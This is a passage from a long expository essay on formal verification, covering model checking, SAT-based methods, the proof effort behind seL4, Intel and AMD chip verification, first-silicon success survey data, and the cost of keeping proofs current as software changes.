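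The disadvantage is false alarms, since the simplified system may do things that the real one cannot. In 2000 Clarke and four colleagues described a way to refine the simplified system automatically. When the checker finds a violation there, it tries to replay the violation in the real system. If the replay succeeds, the bug is real; otherwise the checker adds just enough detail to the simplified system to rule out that false alarm and starts again. Donaldson notes that this loop can keep adding detail forever without reaching a proof.

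Other ways to reduce the work also depend on the design. A checker can treat arrangements as one if they differ only in which of several interchangeable computers is which. For ten computers that are all connected to each other, this reduces the work by a factor of up to 3.6 million (10 × 9 × … × 1), but if they form a ring, the factor is only about ten.

### Searching with SAT solvers

By the late 1990s memory had become the main bottleneck, because BDDs can grow exponentially. The survey *Bounded Model Checking* (2003) describes an alternative from 1999 that uses a SAT solver. The tool encodes a fixed number of steps of the system as one logical formula, which is satisfiable only if some run of that length reaches a violation. A satisfying assignment gives the faulty run. If there is none, the system is safe for that many steps, but a longer run may still fail. A search limited to 30 steps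 would miss a bug like the one in DynamoDB, which takes at least 35 steps to reach.

IC3, an algorithm by Aaron Bradley, uses SAT solvers to prove safety for runs of any length. *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* describes how it builds a proof from many small facts about which states the system can reach. For example, a 64-bit counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each step never equals 7. It takes 2⁶³ steps to return to 0, far too many to write out, but its last bit is 0 at the start and stays 0 after every step, which rules out all odd numbers. This fact is an invariant like the one in Hoare's division proof, except that IC3 finds it without help.

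IC3 came third in a 2010 competition for hardware model checkers, narrowly behind two mature systems that combined several methods. In *Understanding IC3*, Bradley soon counted it among the best SAT-based tools of its kind. Data abstraction, an older idea, remained useful alongside it. *Empirical Evaluation of IC3-Based Model Checking Techniques on Verilog RTL Designs*, by Goel and Sakallah, compared six checkers based on IC3 and found that the one that also abstracted data did best on large industrial designs.

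### Better algorithms or faster computers?

Computers also became much faster over these decades, which could explain the progress without any advance in verification. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, separated the effect of faster computers from that of better solvers by running old and new SAT solvers on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019. They gave each solver 200 problems, with up to 15 minutes per problem. The table shows the average number of problems solved by three old solvers and by three new ones.

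| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

Using only the newer computer added 27 solved problems, using only the newer solvers added 41, and using both added 138. About half of the total gain therefore required both. One likely reason is that developers tune solvers for the machines of their day. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one. Twenty years of better hardware raised the total for the 1996 solver Grasp only from 73 to 76.

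The experiment probably understates the progress in algorithms. Fichte and colleagues avoided the enormous problems in recent competitions, which would not have run on the old computer, and the new solvers came close to solving all 200 problems in the test. The old solvers also had clause learning, in which a solver that reaches a dead end identifies the choices that caused it and never repeats that combination. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has written two simple solvers, and on the 2019 computer the one with clause learning solved 98 problems while the one without it solved four.

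Faster computers help builders as well as verifiers, so they would not by themselves have closed a gap between the size of systems people could build and the size they could verify. Verifiers needed new algorithms to benefit much from the faster machines.

### The largest proved and the largest built

Model checkers mostly verify particular properties, while proofs of functional correctness cover much smaller programs. In the 1970s a team at UCLA tried to verify a secure version of Unix but finished only part of the proof. In the late 1980s William Bevier completed a proof of KIT, an idealised kernel with a few hundred lines of assembly code. The next table compares the largest proved kernels and two train-control systems with the Linux kernel at about the same time.

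| Year | Proved system | Lines proved | Lines in Linux | Linux lines per proved line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | KIT kernel | A few hundred | 176,000 | Several hundred |
| 2009 | seL4 kernel | 8,700 | About 12 million | 1,400 |
| 2025 | seL4 kernel | About 10,000 | About 40 million | 4,000 |
| 1999 | Paris Métro line 14 | 86,000 | 1.8 million | 21 |
| 2007 | Paris airport shuttle | 158,000 | About 8 million | 50 |

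For kernels, the gap roughly tripled between 2009 and 2025, before AI began to write proofs, and it had probably been widening before 2009 too. Someone would have had to verify a kernel of about 29,000 lines by 2025 to keep the 2009 ratio, and no published proof came near that. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) still put the limit of machine-checked proof at thousands of lines, and described the work as worthwhile only for research or where correctness is very important.

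The gap is also large when measured in years. The kernel of Sixth Edition Unix, released in 1975, had about 9,000 lines. The largest kernel that anyone could prove correct in 2009 was about as long as one in everyday use 34 years earlier.

But Linux is a harsh comparison, because more than half of it consists of device drivers, which seL4 leaves out and most of which any one computer never runs. seL4's designers also wanted a small kernel, so the difficulty of proof has little to do with why its size hardly changed after 2009. A better sign of difficulty is that the version of seL4 for several processor cores was still unverified when *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* appeared. The post attributes this to a lack of good methods for reasoning about programs that run at the same time.

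The train systems show that much larger proofs were possible for suitable software. The airport shuttle's code was almost twice as long as line 14's, yet Jean-Raymond Abrial, who created the B method, reported that its interactive proofs took 4.6 person-months instead of 7.1. Tools proved about 97% of the formulas automatically. Linux grew faster than the train proofs too, but their makers did not need to prove anything the size of Linux. On line 14, the proofs covered the safety-critical software, so the method could handle as much code as the job required.

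### How much work would a whole operating system take?

In *The Economics of Software Quality* (2011), Capers Jones and Olivier Bonsignour estimated that one engineer would need about 36 years to prove the algorithms in Windows 7. Gleirscher and colleagues give the assumptions behind this figure:

1. Windows 7 has 160,000 function points. A function point is a unit for what a program does, rather than how long it is, and Paul Floyd (2013), reviewing the book, notes that Jones and Bonsignour favour it.
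2. There is one provable algorithm for every five function points, which makes 32,000 algorithms.
3. An engineer proves four algorithms a day, so the work takes 8,000 working days, or about 36 years at 220 days a year.

Thirty-six person-years is very little for a product like Windows, though Jones and Bonsignour offered the figure as evidence that proof doesn't scale. If the work could be divided evenly, 36 engineers could do it in a year. Even if only about 5% of software staff have the training, as Jones and Bonsignour estimated, Microsoft could have found 36 who did.

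The figure is far too low for a proof of the whole system. Windows 7 is usually said to have about 40 million lines of code, or 1,250 for each of the 32,000 algorithms. The estimate allows a quarter of a day per algorithm, but at the seL4 team's rate, specifying and proving 1,250 lines would take about 1.7 person-years. An algorithm may be only a small part of those lines, but the rest of the code can also fail. Most of the work in seL4's first refinement went into showing that no operation disturbed facts that other operations relied on, and proving the algorithms separately would leave out most of that work.

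Gleirscher and colleagues object that the estimate treats proof as largely manual, although tools had automated much of it. This would make the estimate too high, so the errors partly cancel. Jones and Bonsignour also assumed that the algorithms and requirements would stay the same until the proofs were finished, which is unrealistic over 36 years. They worried that the proofs would contain mistakes, and cited an anecdote in which every proof did. A mechanical proof checker largely removes that problem.

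*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* assumes that repeating seL4, which has 10,000 lines, would take 8 person-years and that effort grows with the square of a program's size. Linux is 4,000 times as long, so verifying it would take 4,000² × 8, or 128 million person-years. That is about 3.6 million times the figure for Windows, although the two systems are similar in length. If effort grew only in proportion to size, Linux would take 32,000 person-years.

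There is no evidence for either growth rule anywhere near that scale. The quadratic rule comes from statements in proofs about much smaller systems, and the airport shuttle shows that it doesn't hold for all software. Still, one estimate is that Linux had taken 7,500 person-years to build by 2008, and even the lower figure for verifying it is more than four times that. Linux was much smaller then, so this doesn't mean that verifying it would take four times as much effort as building it.

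### Proving less about larger systems

Most teams with large programs gave up full correctness and settled for a weaker result.

| Result | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The code does exactly what its full specification says | seL4, 2009 | 8,700 lines |
| The code has no run-time errors, such as numbers that overflow | Astrée on the Airbus A340, 2003 | 132,000 lines |
| Some of the bugs, with no guarantee about the rest | Fuzzing | Millions of lines |

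Astrée checks for errors such as division by zero, which are errors in any program, so it needed no specification of how an aircraft should fly. It analysed the A340's flight-control program in less than an hour and a half. But its makers had designed it for control software of this kind, which uses no recursion and sets aside all its memory in advance. The trade-off between a program's size and how much can be proved about it also depends on the program. The airport shuttle's developers proved more than Astrée does, about more code, because they had written that code to be proved.

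Donaldson tried to scale verification by proving only one property of one type of program. From 2011, he and his colleagues developed GPUVerify, which checks GPU kernels for data races. A GPU kernel is a function that thousands of threads on a graphics processor run at once, and is unrelated to an operating system kernel. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory location without coordinating and at least one of them changes it, so the result can depend on which thread gets there first.

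GPUVerify avoids modelling thousands of threads, which would have been infeasible. A race always involves exactly two threads, so the tool checks two arbitrary threads and assumes that the others may have done almost anything to the shared memory. Because the pair is arbitrary, proving that it cannot race proves that no pair can. The tool also generates many possible loop invariants and discards those it can't prove, so that programmers don't have to supply them.

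GPUVerify handled most of the kernels in public benchmark collections and found several real races. It gave false alarms when safety depended on values that other threads had written. It could also fail unpredictably, because changing the SMT solver or even simplifying the program sometimes made a check much slower for no apparent reason. Donaldson concluded that this unpredictability limited the tool more than kernel size did.

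People also kept asking Donaldson whether the compiler for these kernels could be trusted. He and a student, Christopher Lidbury, built CLsmith, a fuzzer that tests compilers with randomly generated programs. It found more than 50 compiler bugs. Graphics compilers were harder to test because the rules for rounding are so loose that a program has no single correct image. Donaldson's next tool, GraphicsFuzz, therefore rewrote a program in ways that should not visibly change its image, then compared the images from the two versions. It found bugs in every combination of graphics processor and driver that his team tested. One bug let a malicious web page on a Samsung phone read the contents of other browser tabs.

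Google bought the company behind GraphicsFuzz in 2018 and used the method to add tests that new graphics drivers must pass. For Donaldson, after years of explaining false alarms, it was a revelation that fuzzing "just works" on large projects. He kept using formal methods when the thing to be checked was small. With engineers at Google, his group modelled the control-flow rules of SPIR-V, a standard language for graphics programs, and used a tool to search every case up to a modest size. The search found faults in the official rules that showed up even in small examples, and the standard now includes the group's simpler version of the rules.

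## Has checking kept pace in chip design?

Fixing a mistake in a processor's circuits usually means replacing the chip, whereas a software company can fix a faulty graphics driver by releasing a new version. Chip makers therefore have a strong reason to pay for assurance, which most software companies lacked, and their record shows how well checking keeps up when companies fund it.

In 1994 Intel's new Pentium processor turned out to divide some numbers wrongly. For example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 is about 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374. The chip used a lookup table to work out quotients, and some of the table's entries were missing. In January 1995 Intel announced a $475 million charge against its earnings, according to O'Leary (2016), in *Chips with Confidence*. That is almost 80 times the cost of the whole seL4 project, which was about $6 million. O'Leary, an Intel engineer,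 also cites a 2003 analysis estimating that a similar bug could cost $12 billion at the sales volumes of that time.

### A proof of division at AMD

In the spring of 1995 Intel's competitor AMD had not yet manufactured the K5, its first processor in the Pentium's class, so it could still correct any mistake in the way the chip divided. It hired two outside experts in machine-checked proof, J Moore and Matt Kaufmann, to work with Thomas Lynch, who had designed the division program. Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann (1998), in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program*, describe how the K5 divides p by d:

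1. It looks up a rough value of 1/d in a table, accurate to about 8 bits.
2. It improves this estimate twice, each time replacing the estimate s with s × (2 − s × d). If d is 1.5 and s starts at 0.66, the first round gives 0.6666 and the second gives 0.66666666, so each round doubles the number of correct digits.
3. It multiplies the estimate by p to get the first part of the quotient, subtracts d times that part from p, and repeats this with the remainder, as in long division, until it has four parts.
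4. It adds up the parts and rounds the total in the way the user has chosen.

The chip can store only a limited number of digits, so many of these steps introduce small errors. Moore and colleagues proved that the program still returns the correctly rounded quotient for every pair of ordinary numbers in the chip's 80-bit format, unless d is zero. Testing could not have established this, because two 80-bit inputs have about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible combinations.

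The proof of the 32-line program needed more than 1,600 definitions and lemmas. One reason, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *AMD5k86 Floating-Point Division*, is that Moore and his two collaborators first had to formalise and prove much of the "folklore" of computer arithmetic. They still finished the proof in nine weeks, and only Moore worked on it full time, so the total effort was at most about half a person-year.

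The proof found no bug in the division program. David Russinoff did a similar proof for the K5's square root, and his analysis led to a change in the microcode (the small programs stored inside a processor), as he reports in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance*. Both proofs concern programs that run on the chip's circuits. Moore and colleagues assumed that the adder, multiplier and rounding unit work as described. They also left out special values such as infinity, which AMD tested exhaustively.

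### Proof in place of testing at Intel

Intel had funded university research on verifying arithmetic circuits since 1990 and set up its own research group in early 1995. By O'Leary's account, the group verified the complete floating-point unit of the Pentium Pro, the part that calculates with fractions, in 1997 and 1998. Intel began to use the method in production in 1999, five years after the Pentium bug and nine years after the first funding. The software methods in the previous sections took an average of 18.5 years to go from a first paper to ordinary practice in one company. These periods are measured from different starting points, but the bug clearly gave Intel a reason to hurry.

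At first, formal proof supplemented testing. Intel's engineers found 7,855 logic bugs in the Pentium 4 before sending the design to the factory, just over 100 of them through formal verification. But they believed their other checks before manufacture would have missed about 20 of those. One was a multiplication bug that random tests would have hit about once in 5 × 10²⁰ attempts, and the engineers thought it could have led to a recall like the original Pentium's.

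*Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues) explains why proof tends to seem not worth the effort when added to testing. Thorough testing finds most of the bugs and gets most of the credit. A little proof then finds nothing new, and a lot of proof finds only a few more bugs. For the Core i7, released in 2008, Intel therefore replaced most of the testing of one large component, the execution cluster, with proof. The cluster carries out all the processor's calculations and implements more than 2,700 microinstructions, the simple operations into which the processor breaks down a program.

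The team relied mainly on symbolic simulation. An ordinary simulator feeds a circuit particular values, like 1 and 0, and shows the output. A symbolic simulator feeds it variables, like p and q, and works out a formula for each output. For a circuit that adds two single bits, the carry should be 1 when both p and q are 1, and the sum should be 1 when exactly one of them is. If the formulas match this specification, one run has verified all four cases. One run can likewise cover every input to an 80-bit operation, as long as the formulas stay small.

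The tools store Boolean functions as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which don't stay small for multiplication. Intel's engineers avoided this problem by splitting a multiplier into stages. They checked each stage by symbolic simulation, then used a proof assistant to show that the stages together multiply correctly.

The effort took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people working at any one time. Kaivola and colleagues say a team testing such a cluster would have been about the same size or slightly smaller. A new Intel processor took more than 500 engineers two to three years, or at least 1,000 person-years, so the proofs took at most 2% of the project's labor. The team could reuse methods and code from earlier processors and thought its success depended on them. A company starting from nothing would have needed much more time.

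Three bugs in the execution cluster got through to the first manufactured chips, the lowest number for any cluster. Tests of the full chip design caught two others that the proofs had missed. The proofs missed three of the five bugs because the specification was wrong, and the other two because the team had not finished the relevant proof in time. The team finished most of the proofs before the design went to the factory and the rest before the chip was ready for sale, so customers did not have to wait for this assurance.

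Praxis and Matra got their results with proof partly by writing software that was easy to verify. Intel's designers did little to make their circuits easy to verify. According to Kaivola and colleagues, formal verification often had little influence on the design, and designers optimised their circuits until they were "almost wrong". For instance, the Core i7 saves power by switching off the clock signal in idle areas of the chip. This is one reason the invariant for the cluster's control logic had about 800 parts.

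### How much of a project goes into checking

AMD and Intel applied proof where it worked best, and people who worked on those projects wrote the accounts of them. For the industry as a whole, the best figures come from surveys that Siemens, which sells chip design and verification software, has commissioned from Wilson Research Group. The surveys began in 2007, and most have been two years apart. Harry Foster, the chief scientist for verification at Siemens, writes up the results. *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2020) reports a sample of 1,492 people and a margin of error of 3 percentage points.

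"Verification" in these surveys mostly means testing a simulation of the design, though it includes proof. Siemens asks about staff numbers, schedules and redesigns, among other things, but does not ask respondents directly how much of their effort goes into verification. Siemens' *Part 3* of the 2022 results explains that so many articles open with a figure of 70% that respondents would just repeat it.

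The answers about project time give a lower figure. According to Siemens, verification took on average 49% of a project's time in 2007 and 56% in 2010 and 2012. The figure was 57% in the 2014 results and 53% in the 2018 results (Siemens, *Part 8* of each). The *2026 Functional Verification Study*, from Siemens' training site Verification Academy, reports that it was still roughly half in 2026. By this measure, the balance between building and checking has barely changed in almost twenty years.

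The number of people has changed much more. Siemens' *Part 8* of the 2022 results covers custom chip projects and counts engineers at each project's busiest point. Between 2007 and 2022, the average number of verification engineers grew by 6.2% a year, and the average number of designers by 2.7%. By 2022, projects had about one verification engineer per designer, and five per designer was not unusual for processors. Designers also spent 49% of their time on verification.

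These figures allow a rough estimate of the effort ratio. Take a project with ten designers and ten verification engineers.

1. The designers put 51% of their time, the equivalent of 5.1 people, into design.
2. The other 4.9 designers' worth of time goes into verification, along with the ten verification engineers, which makes 14.9 people.
3. The effort ratio is 14.9 divided by 5.1, or about 2.9.

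With fifty verification engineers to ten designers, as on some processor projects, the ratio of checking to design work would be almost 11. In 2007, if the growth rates are right, ten designers worked with about six verification engineers. If those designers split their time between design and checking as designers did in 2022, the ratio was about 2.1. The estimate treats peak staff numbers as if they held for the whole project, so only the direction of change is reasonably safe. On these figures, the ratio rose by more than a third in 15 years, and in 2007 it was already above the range of 1 to 2 that Hoare's figures implied for software testing in 1969. Strong demand made companies willing to pay for more checking, but it did not make checking take less work than building.

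Formal tools do part of the checking. O'Leary says that companies across the industry use tools that prove two versions of a circuit equivalent, and the summary of Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes growing use of formal verification in general. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that projects using formal verification and other advanced methods needed fewer redesigns in 2024. These methods may not be the reason, since a well-organised team is more likely both to use them and to get its design right. Semiconductor Engineering's *ASIC/IC Trends With A Focus On Factors Of Silicon Success*, which Siemens staff wrote about the 2018 survey, also points out that the survey answers don't show how well a project used a method.

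### First chips that need no redesign

Siemens measures the result of this checking mainly by first-silicon success, the share of projects whose first manufactured chip can go into production without a redesign. For about twenty years the share was close to 30%. In *Part 12* of its 2022 results, Siemens reported 24%, the lowest figure until then, and the share has since fallen much further.

| Survey | Respondents | Projects behind schedule | First-silicon success |
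|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | 1,492 in 2020 | About two thirds | About 30% |
| 2022 | 980 | 66% | 24% |
| 2024 | 597 | 75% | 14% |
| 2026 | 604 | Most | 5% |

The number of respondents for 2022 comes from SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, and the figure for late projects in 2024 comes from Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. The success rates are for custom chips only. Of the 604 respondents in 2026, 284 worked instead on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer can reconfigure after manufacture.

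Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* treats the long stable period before about 2020 as a sign that verification capability was rising along with design complexity. By the estimate above, though, that stability required a rising effort ratio. There are also several reasons to doubt that the later fall means verification has been losing ground.

Chance does not explain the fall from 14.4% in 2024 to 5% in 2026. If all 320 people who worked on custom chips in 2026 answered the question, 5% is 16 people, and the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points, much smaller than the fall.

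A more serious possibility is that the mix of respondents changed. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says that Siemens found respondents through industry lists, which included members of Verification Academy, until 2022, and that from 2024 it used a company that supplies qualified respondents. The wording of recurring questions stayed the same, but the newer method seems to have reached more people responsible for whole systems, who may hear of more kinds of failure. Figures from before and after the change are therefore not directly comparable. However, the 2024 report says that its respondents still came from industry lists. If that is right, the method changed between the 14% and 5% figures, not between the 24% and 14% figures. Either way, only one of the two large drops spans the change of method.

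The 2026 sample also contains many people who work on CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to verify. Even if none of these projects succeeded at the first attempt and all others succeeded at the 2024 average rate of 14.4%, the hard projects would have to make up 65% of the sample to bring the average down to 5%. Some of them presumably do succeed, and the 2024 sample must also have included such projects, so the change in mix probably explains only part of the drop. The change also partly reflects a real shift in the industry, which is building many more of these chips.

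Many redesigns have causes other than faulty logic. Between 2012 and 2018 logic and clocking errors became less common as causes of redesign, but first-silicon success fell because of other problems, such as signals that arrived too early or too late, drops in voltage, and faults where digital and analog circuits meet. In 2022 almost half of the smallest designs, those with fewer than a million logic gates, needed a redesign because of analog problems. Clarke reports that in 2024 the percentages for logic errors were stable or falling, while errors in manufacturing yield, reliability, safety and security were rising.

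Logic verification may still be partly to blame, because logic errors remained the leading cause of redesigns in 2024. The share of projects that needed a redesign rose from 76% in 2022 to about 86% in 2024. If logic errors contributed to the same fraction of redesigns in both years, the share of projects they affected rose by about an eighth.

A redesign can also be a deliberate choice. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, which sells chip design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chip makers plan for up to four redesigns. Matt Graham of Cadence, another supplier, said that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year, and that nobody was hiring enough staff to match. A company that chooses to make a trial chip and correct it has not failed at assurance, because the customer never sees the faulty version. But planned redesigns can't be the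 whole explanation, since the 2026 survey also found more bugs in FPGA designs that had reached production.

Siemens sells verification software, so it has a commercial interest in reporting that chip verification is going badly. A 2025 article in which Foster discussed the 14% figure also recommended the company's software. But Siemens says it kept its customer list out of the sample, and it had the same products to sell in the years when the figure stayed near 30%.

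In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Foster writes that the results do not establish that any single factor, such as processors, AI acceleration or safety requirements, lowered first-silicon success. He thinks the range of things engineers have to verify may have grown faster than the traditional idea of verification.

The fall is probably real, because it began before the change in recruitment, whichever account of the date is right. But the survey doesn't reliably measure how large the fall is. The fall is also stronger evidence that companies struggle to check whole systems than that they have become worse at checking logic.

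AI has not reversed the trend so far. In Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of the 2026 respondents said they used AI in verification beyond trials, mainly to find the causes of failures and to write tests. Only 9% had integrated it broadly into their verification work. The survey counted older machine-learning and optimisation methods as AI, so the 82.8% figure is weak evidence of how many used recent models.

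### Where proof stops on a chip

Because demand is strong, proof has spread much further in chip design than in operating systems. The description of one Intel cluster usually has a few hundred thousand lines, more than twenty times as many as seL4, although a line that describes hardware is not equivalent to a line of C. O'Leary reports that by 2016 Intel was applying its method to virtually all the circuits that do calculations in its processors and graphics chips, and AMD, IBM and Centaur were using similar approaches.

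But the execution cluster is only one of four main parts of a processor core, and the microcode is about as complex as another of those parts. The Pentium 4's design had more than a million lines, and its engineers thought a proof of the whole design was far beyond the tools of the time. Computing power also limits testing of whole chips. A simulation of the full Core i7 design ran at two or three cycles a second, while the real chip ran at 2.66 billion. So all the simulation that a large group of computers could do before manufacture covered only as many cycles as the chip runs in a few minutes.

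O'Leary attributes much of the remaining difficulty to specifications. Engineers can state exactly what multiplication should do, but for most other functions the designers' intentions exist only as English text, tables and diagrams. A proof about one part of a chip also needs an accurate description of the parts around it, and the work of writing these descriptions discourages people from using formal methods.

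In one of the three bugs that escaped in the Core i7, the execution cluster followed its protocol with the memory cluster exactly, but the protocol was wrong, so the processor signalled the wrong kind of error. *Five Signals* describes the same pattern in recent chips, where every block can be correct and every formal property can hold, yet the product can still fail once hardware, software and power management interact. For AI accelerators, the specification may be missing altogether. Foster told Semiconductor Engineering that the accelerators' workloads introduce behaviour that varies from run to run, and that "we don't even know how to describe" it.

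## Do proofs keep up when the system changes?

A chip's circuits stay the same after manufacture, but programmers keep changing software, and a proof covers only the version it was written for. Verification can therefore fall behind again with every change. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought this alone would defeat program verification. In a 1979 passage that Donaldson quotes, they allowed that a fanatical researcher might spend two or three years verifying a significant piece of software if it were sure to stay the same. But they noted that real programs need maintenance, and they did not expect a changed program to take less work to verify than the original.

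Taken literally, this means every change requires as much proof work as the first version did. The seL4 team changed its kernel several times while proving it correct, so we can check this against the team's records.

### What changes to seL4 cost

Klein and colleagues could not say in general how much work a change would take, but they reported how much particular changes had taken. The last column compares the work of re-verifying after each change with the proof work the team had already done.

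| Change | Share of the code | Design and programming | Re-verification | Share of earlier proof effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations | Small | – | Low, roughly in proportion to the change | – |
| A system call that combines existing ones | – | 1 day | Under 1 person-week | Under 1% |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% changed, 37% added | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years | 32% |
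| Reply capabilities | Under 5% | – | About 1 person-year | 17% |

None of these changes took close to 100% of the earlier proof effort, but the size of a change was a poor guide to the effort it required. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces changed or added code equal to about half of the existing prototype and took a third of the earlier proof effort. For reply capabilities, the proof effort, as a percentage of the earlier effort, was more than three times the percentage of code changed.

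The changes were also no easier to prove, relative to the work of building them, than the kernel itself, which took about five times as much work to prove as to build. The new system call took up to five days of proof for one day of programming. If "several" person-months means three to six, the ratio of proof to programming work for the page tables and the rest was between 3 and 8. Re-verifying took less work than the original proof mainly because there was less to build.

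Fixes for coding errors, a common kind of change, almost disappear after a proof. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009.

### Why a small change can break distant proofs

A capability in seL4 is a token that entitles a program to use a particular object, such as a block of memory. When one program calls another and waits for an answer, the kernel creates a reply capability that lets the second program answer once, then deletes it.

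Creating or deleting a capability is safe only if many conditions hold, so the kernel had previously done so only in tightly controlled operations. Now it had to create and delete capabilities while passing a message. The team had to prove that the conditions held on many new paths through the code, and found that some did not. It then wrote special-case proofs or changed an existing invariant, which meant proving the changed invariant for the whole kernel.

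One of seL4's invariants is that if a reply capability exists for a thread (a running sequence of instructions), that thread must be waiting for a reply. The capability and the thread can be anywhere in memory. Any operation that wakes or stops a thread could therefore break the invariant, even if its code doesn't refer to reply capabilities.

A proof that checks each of ten operations against each of ten invariants has 100 checks, and an eleventh operation adds ten more. Rewriting one invariant means redoing ten checks, however short the new version is, and rewriting five means redoing half of the original proof. A change that altered all ten invariants would fully confirm the 1979 prediction, but the team's records contain no such change.

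### Features that shipped before their proofs

Since 2009 the developers have released many features before proving them correct. Users select these features when they build the kernel, so anyone who needs the proof can leave them out and keep the verified version. For most of these features, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 releases* lists the release in which the feature first appeared. For some, the release number gives only the latest date the feature could have appeared, so the table shows the minimum wait for a proof.

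| Feature | First release | Proof of functional correctness | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit Intel processors | 4.0.0, before April 2018 | July 2018 | At least 3 months |
| 64-bit RISC-V processors | 9.0.1, before November 2019 | June 2020 | At least 7 months |
| 64-bit Arm processors | 5.0.0, before April 2018 | 2024 | More than 5 years |
| Real-time scheduling | Pre-release by April 2018, main release in November 2019 | 2026, on RISC-V | 6 to 8 years |
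| Several cores on 32-bit Arm | 6.0.0, before April 2018 | None yet | More than 8 years so far |

Functional correctness is only the first of seL4's proofs. The RISC-V team did not extend its proof to the machine code until May 2021, according to microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021). On 64-bit Arm, the proof that programs cannot learn information without authorisation came only in the second half of 2026. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), that proof required new techniques because some data can stay in the processor's registers when the kernel switches between programs.

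The real-time version, MCS, limits how much processor time each program can use. Heiser gives the example of a network driver that may run for 2 microseconds in every 10. The driver can then interrupt a slow safety-critical task without taking the time that task needs. Adding these limits required wide-ranging changes to the kernel. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 MCS pre-release (5.2.0-mcs)*, the developers also moved reply capabilities into a new kind of object, which changed a feature again after it had already taken a person-year to re-verify.

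The developers at first expected to finish the MCS proof in early 2020. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Project Roadmap* then moved the date to the end of that year, and in March 2026 Heiser expected it in 2027. Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, completed the proof for RISC-V by July 2026, according to the foundation's *seL4 News*. Its next task is to port the proof to 64-bit Arm.

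Funding explains part of these waits. The security company HENSOLDT Cyber paid for the RISC-V proof, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre later paid for the 64-bit Arm proof. The MCS proof had no such sponsor for years. A donation paid for its framework, which covers about 500 C functions, and the seL4 Foundation's *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation* then appealed for funds to finish the rest. The six to eight years therefore overstate how long a fully funded team would have needed.

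Multicore is a harder technical problem. The 2009 proof assumes a single processor core, and the kernel keeps interrupts mostly switched off, so very little can interrupt an operation. With several cores, programs on other cores keep running while the kernel works on one. The released multicore version has one lock for the whole kernel, and nobody has proved it correct. The developers are instead working on a proof for a multikernel, which runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules that project to finish in the third quarter of 2028.

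As a result, many configurations of seL4 have no proof. By October 2024 the developers had verified 18 of 32, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 verification*. The others can contain serious bugs. Release 13.0.0 fixed one that could crash the entire system. The bug affected only unverified configurations that combined several cores with virtual machine support.

Changes can also make an old result useless. Researchers had calculated the longest time any seL4 operation could take, which designers of real-time systems need to know. Sillitoe (2026) calls that analysis "completely meaningless" for today's kernel, because the developers have since moved to 64-bit processors and added MCS. Arm had also stopped publishing how long its processors take to execute each instruction. Heiser's group has now redone the analysis for 64-bit RISC-V.

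### Proofs that fail without a real change

An automated prover can fail on a program it has already verified, even when the program's behavior hasn't changed. Donaldson traces this to statements about all values of a variable. An SMT solver handles these statements by using rules of thumb to pick particular values to try.

A solver might be given the fact that an array is in ascending order, meaning a[i] ≤ a[i+1] for every i, and apply it whenever it comes across an element of the array. From a[0] it derives a[0] ≤ a[1], which mentions a[1], so it derives a[1] ≤ a[2], and so on without end. The solver may finish in a second if it tries the useful facts first, but it may run out of time if it starts on this endless chain. The outcome depends on the exact form of the query, even the names of the variables and the order of the assertions.

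The program is still correct after such a failure, but the programmer doesn't know that, because a real bug can produce the same message. The failed attempt also gives little guidance about what to change.

Amazon has met this problem with Dafny, the language of its verified authorization engine. Donaldson reports that the company has named instability as one reason more teams did not adopt Dafny, and has published advice on structuring code to avoid it. Engineers on the authorization engine reported that brittleness grew with the code until it delayed deployments, though Donaldson doesn't say by how long. The delays matter because Amazon had wanted a verified engine partly so that it could change the engine with more confidence.

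Proof assistants also have this problem, in a milder form. Ringer and colleagues note that proofs in large projects can break after seemingly unrelated changes.

### Ways to shorten the delay

The simplest remedy is to rerun the proofs after every edit. Checking is quick enough for teams to do this often, so they learn of a break while the person who caused it still remembers the change. Ringer and colleagues describe a version called regression proving, in which lemmas and their proofs replace the tests that software teams rerun. The analogy is limited because testers can decide which tests to run first based on the lines of code each test executes, but there is no clear equivalent for a lemma with complicated conditions.

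Rerunning proofs only finds the broken ones, and someone still has to fix them. The seL4 developers also run hundreds of ordinary tests on each code change. The tests can reveal an unwanted change before anyone spends time verifying it.

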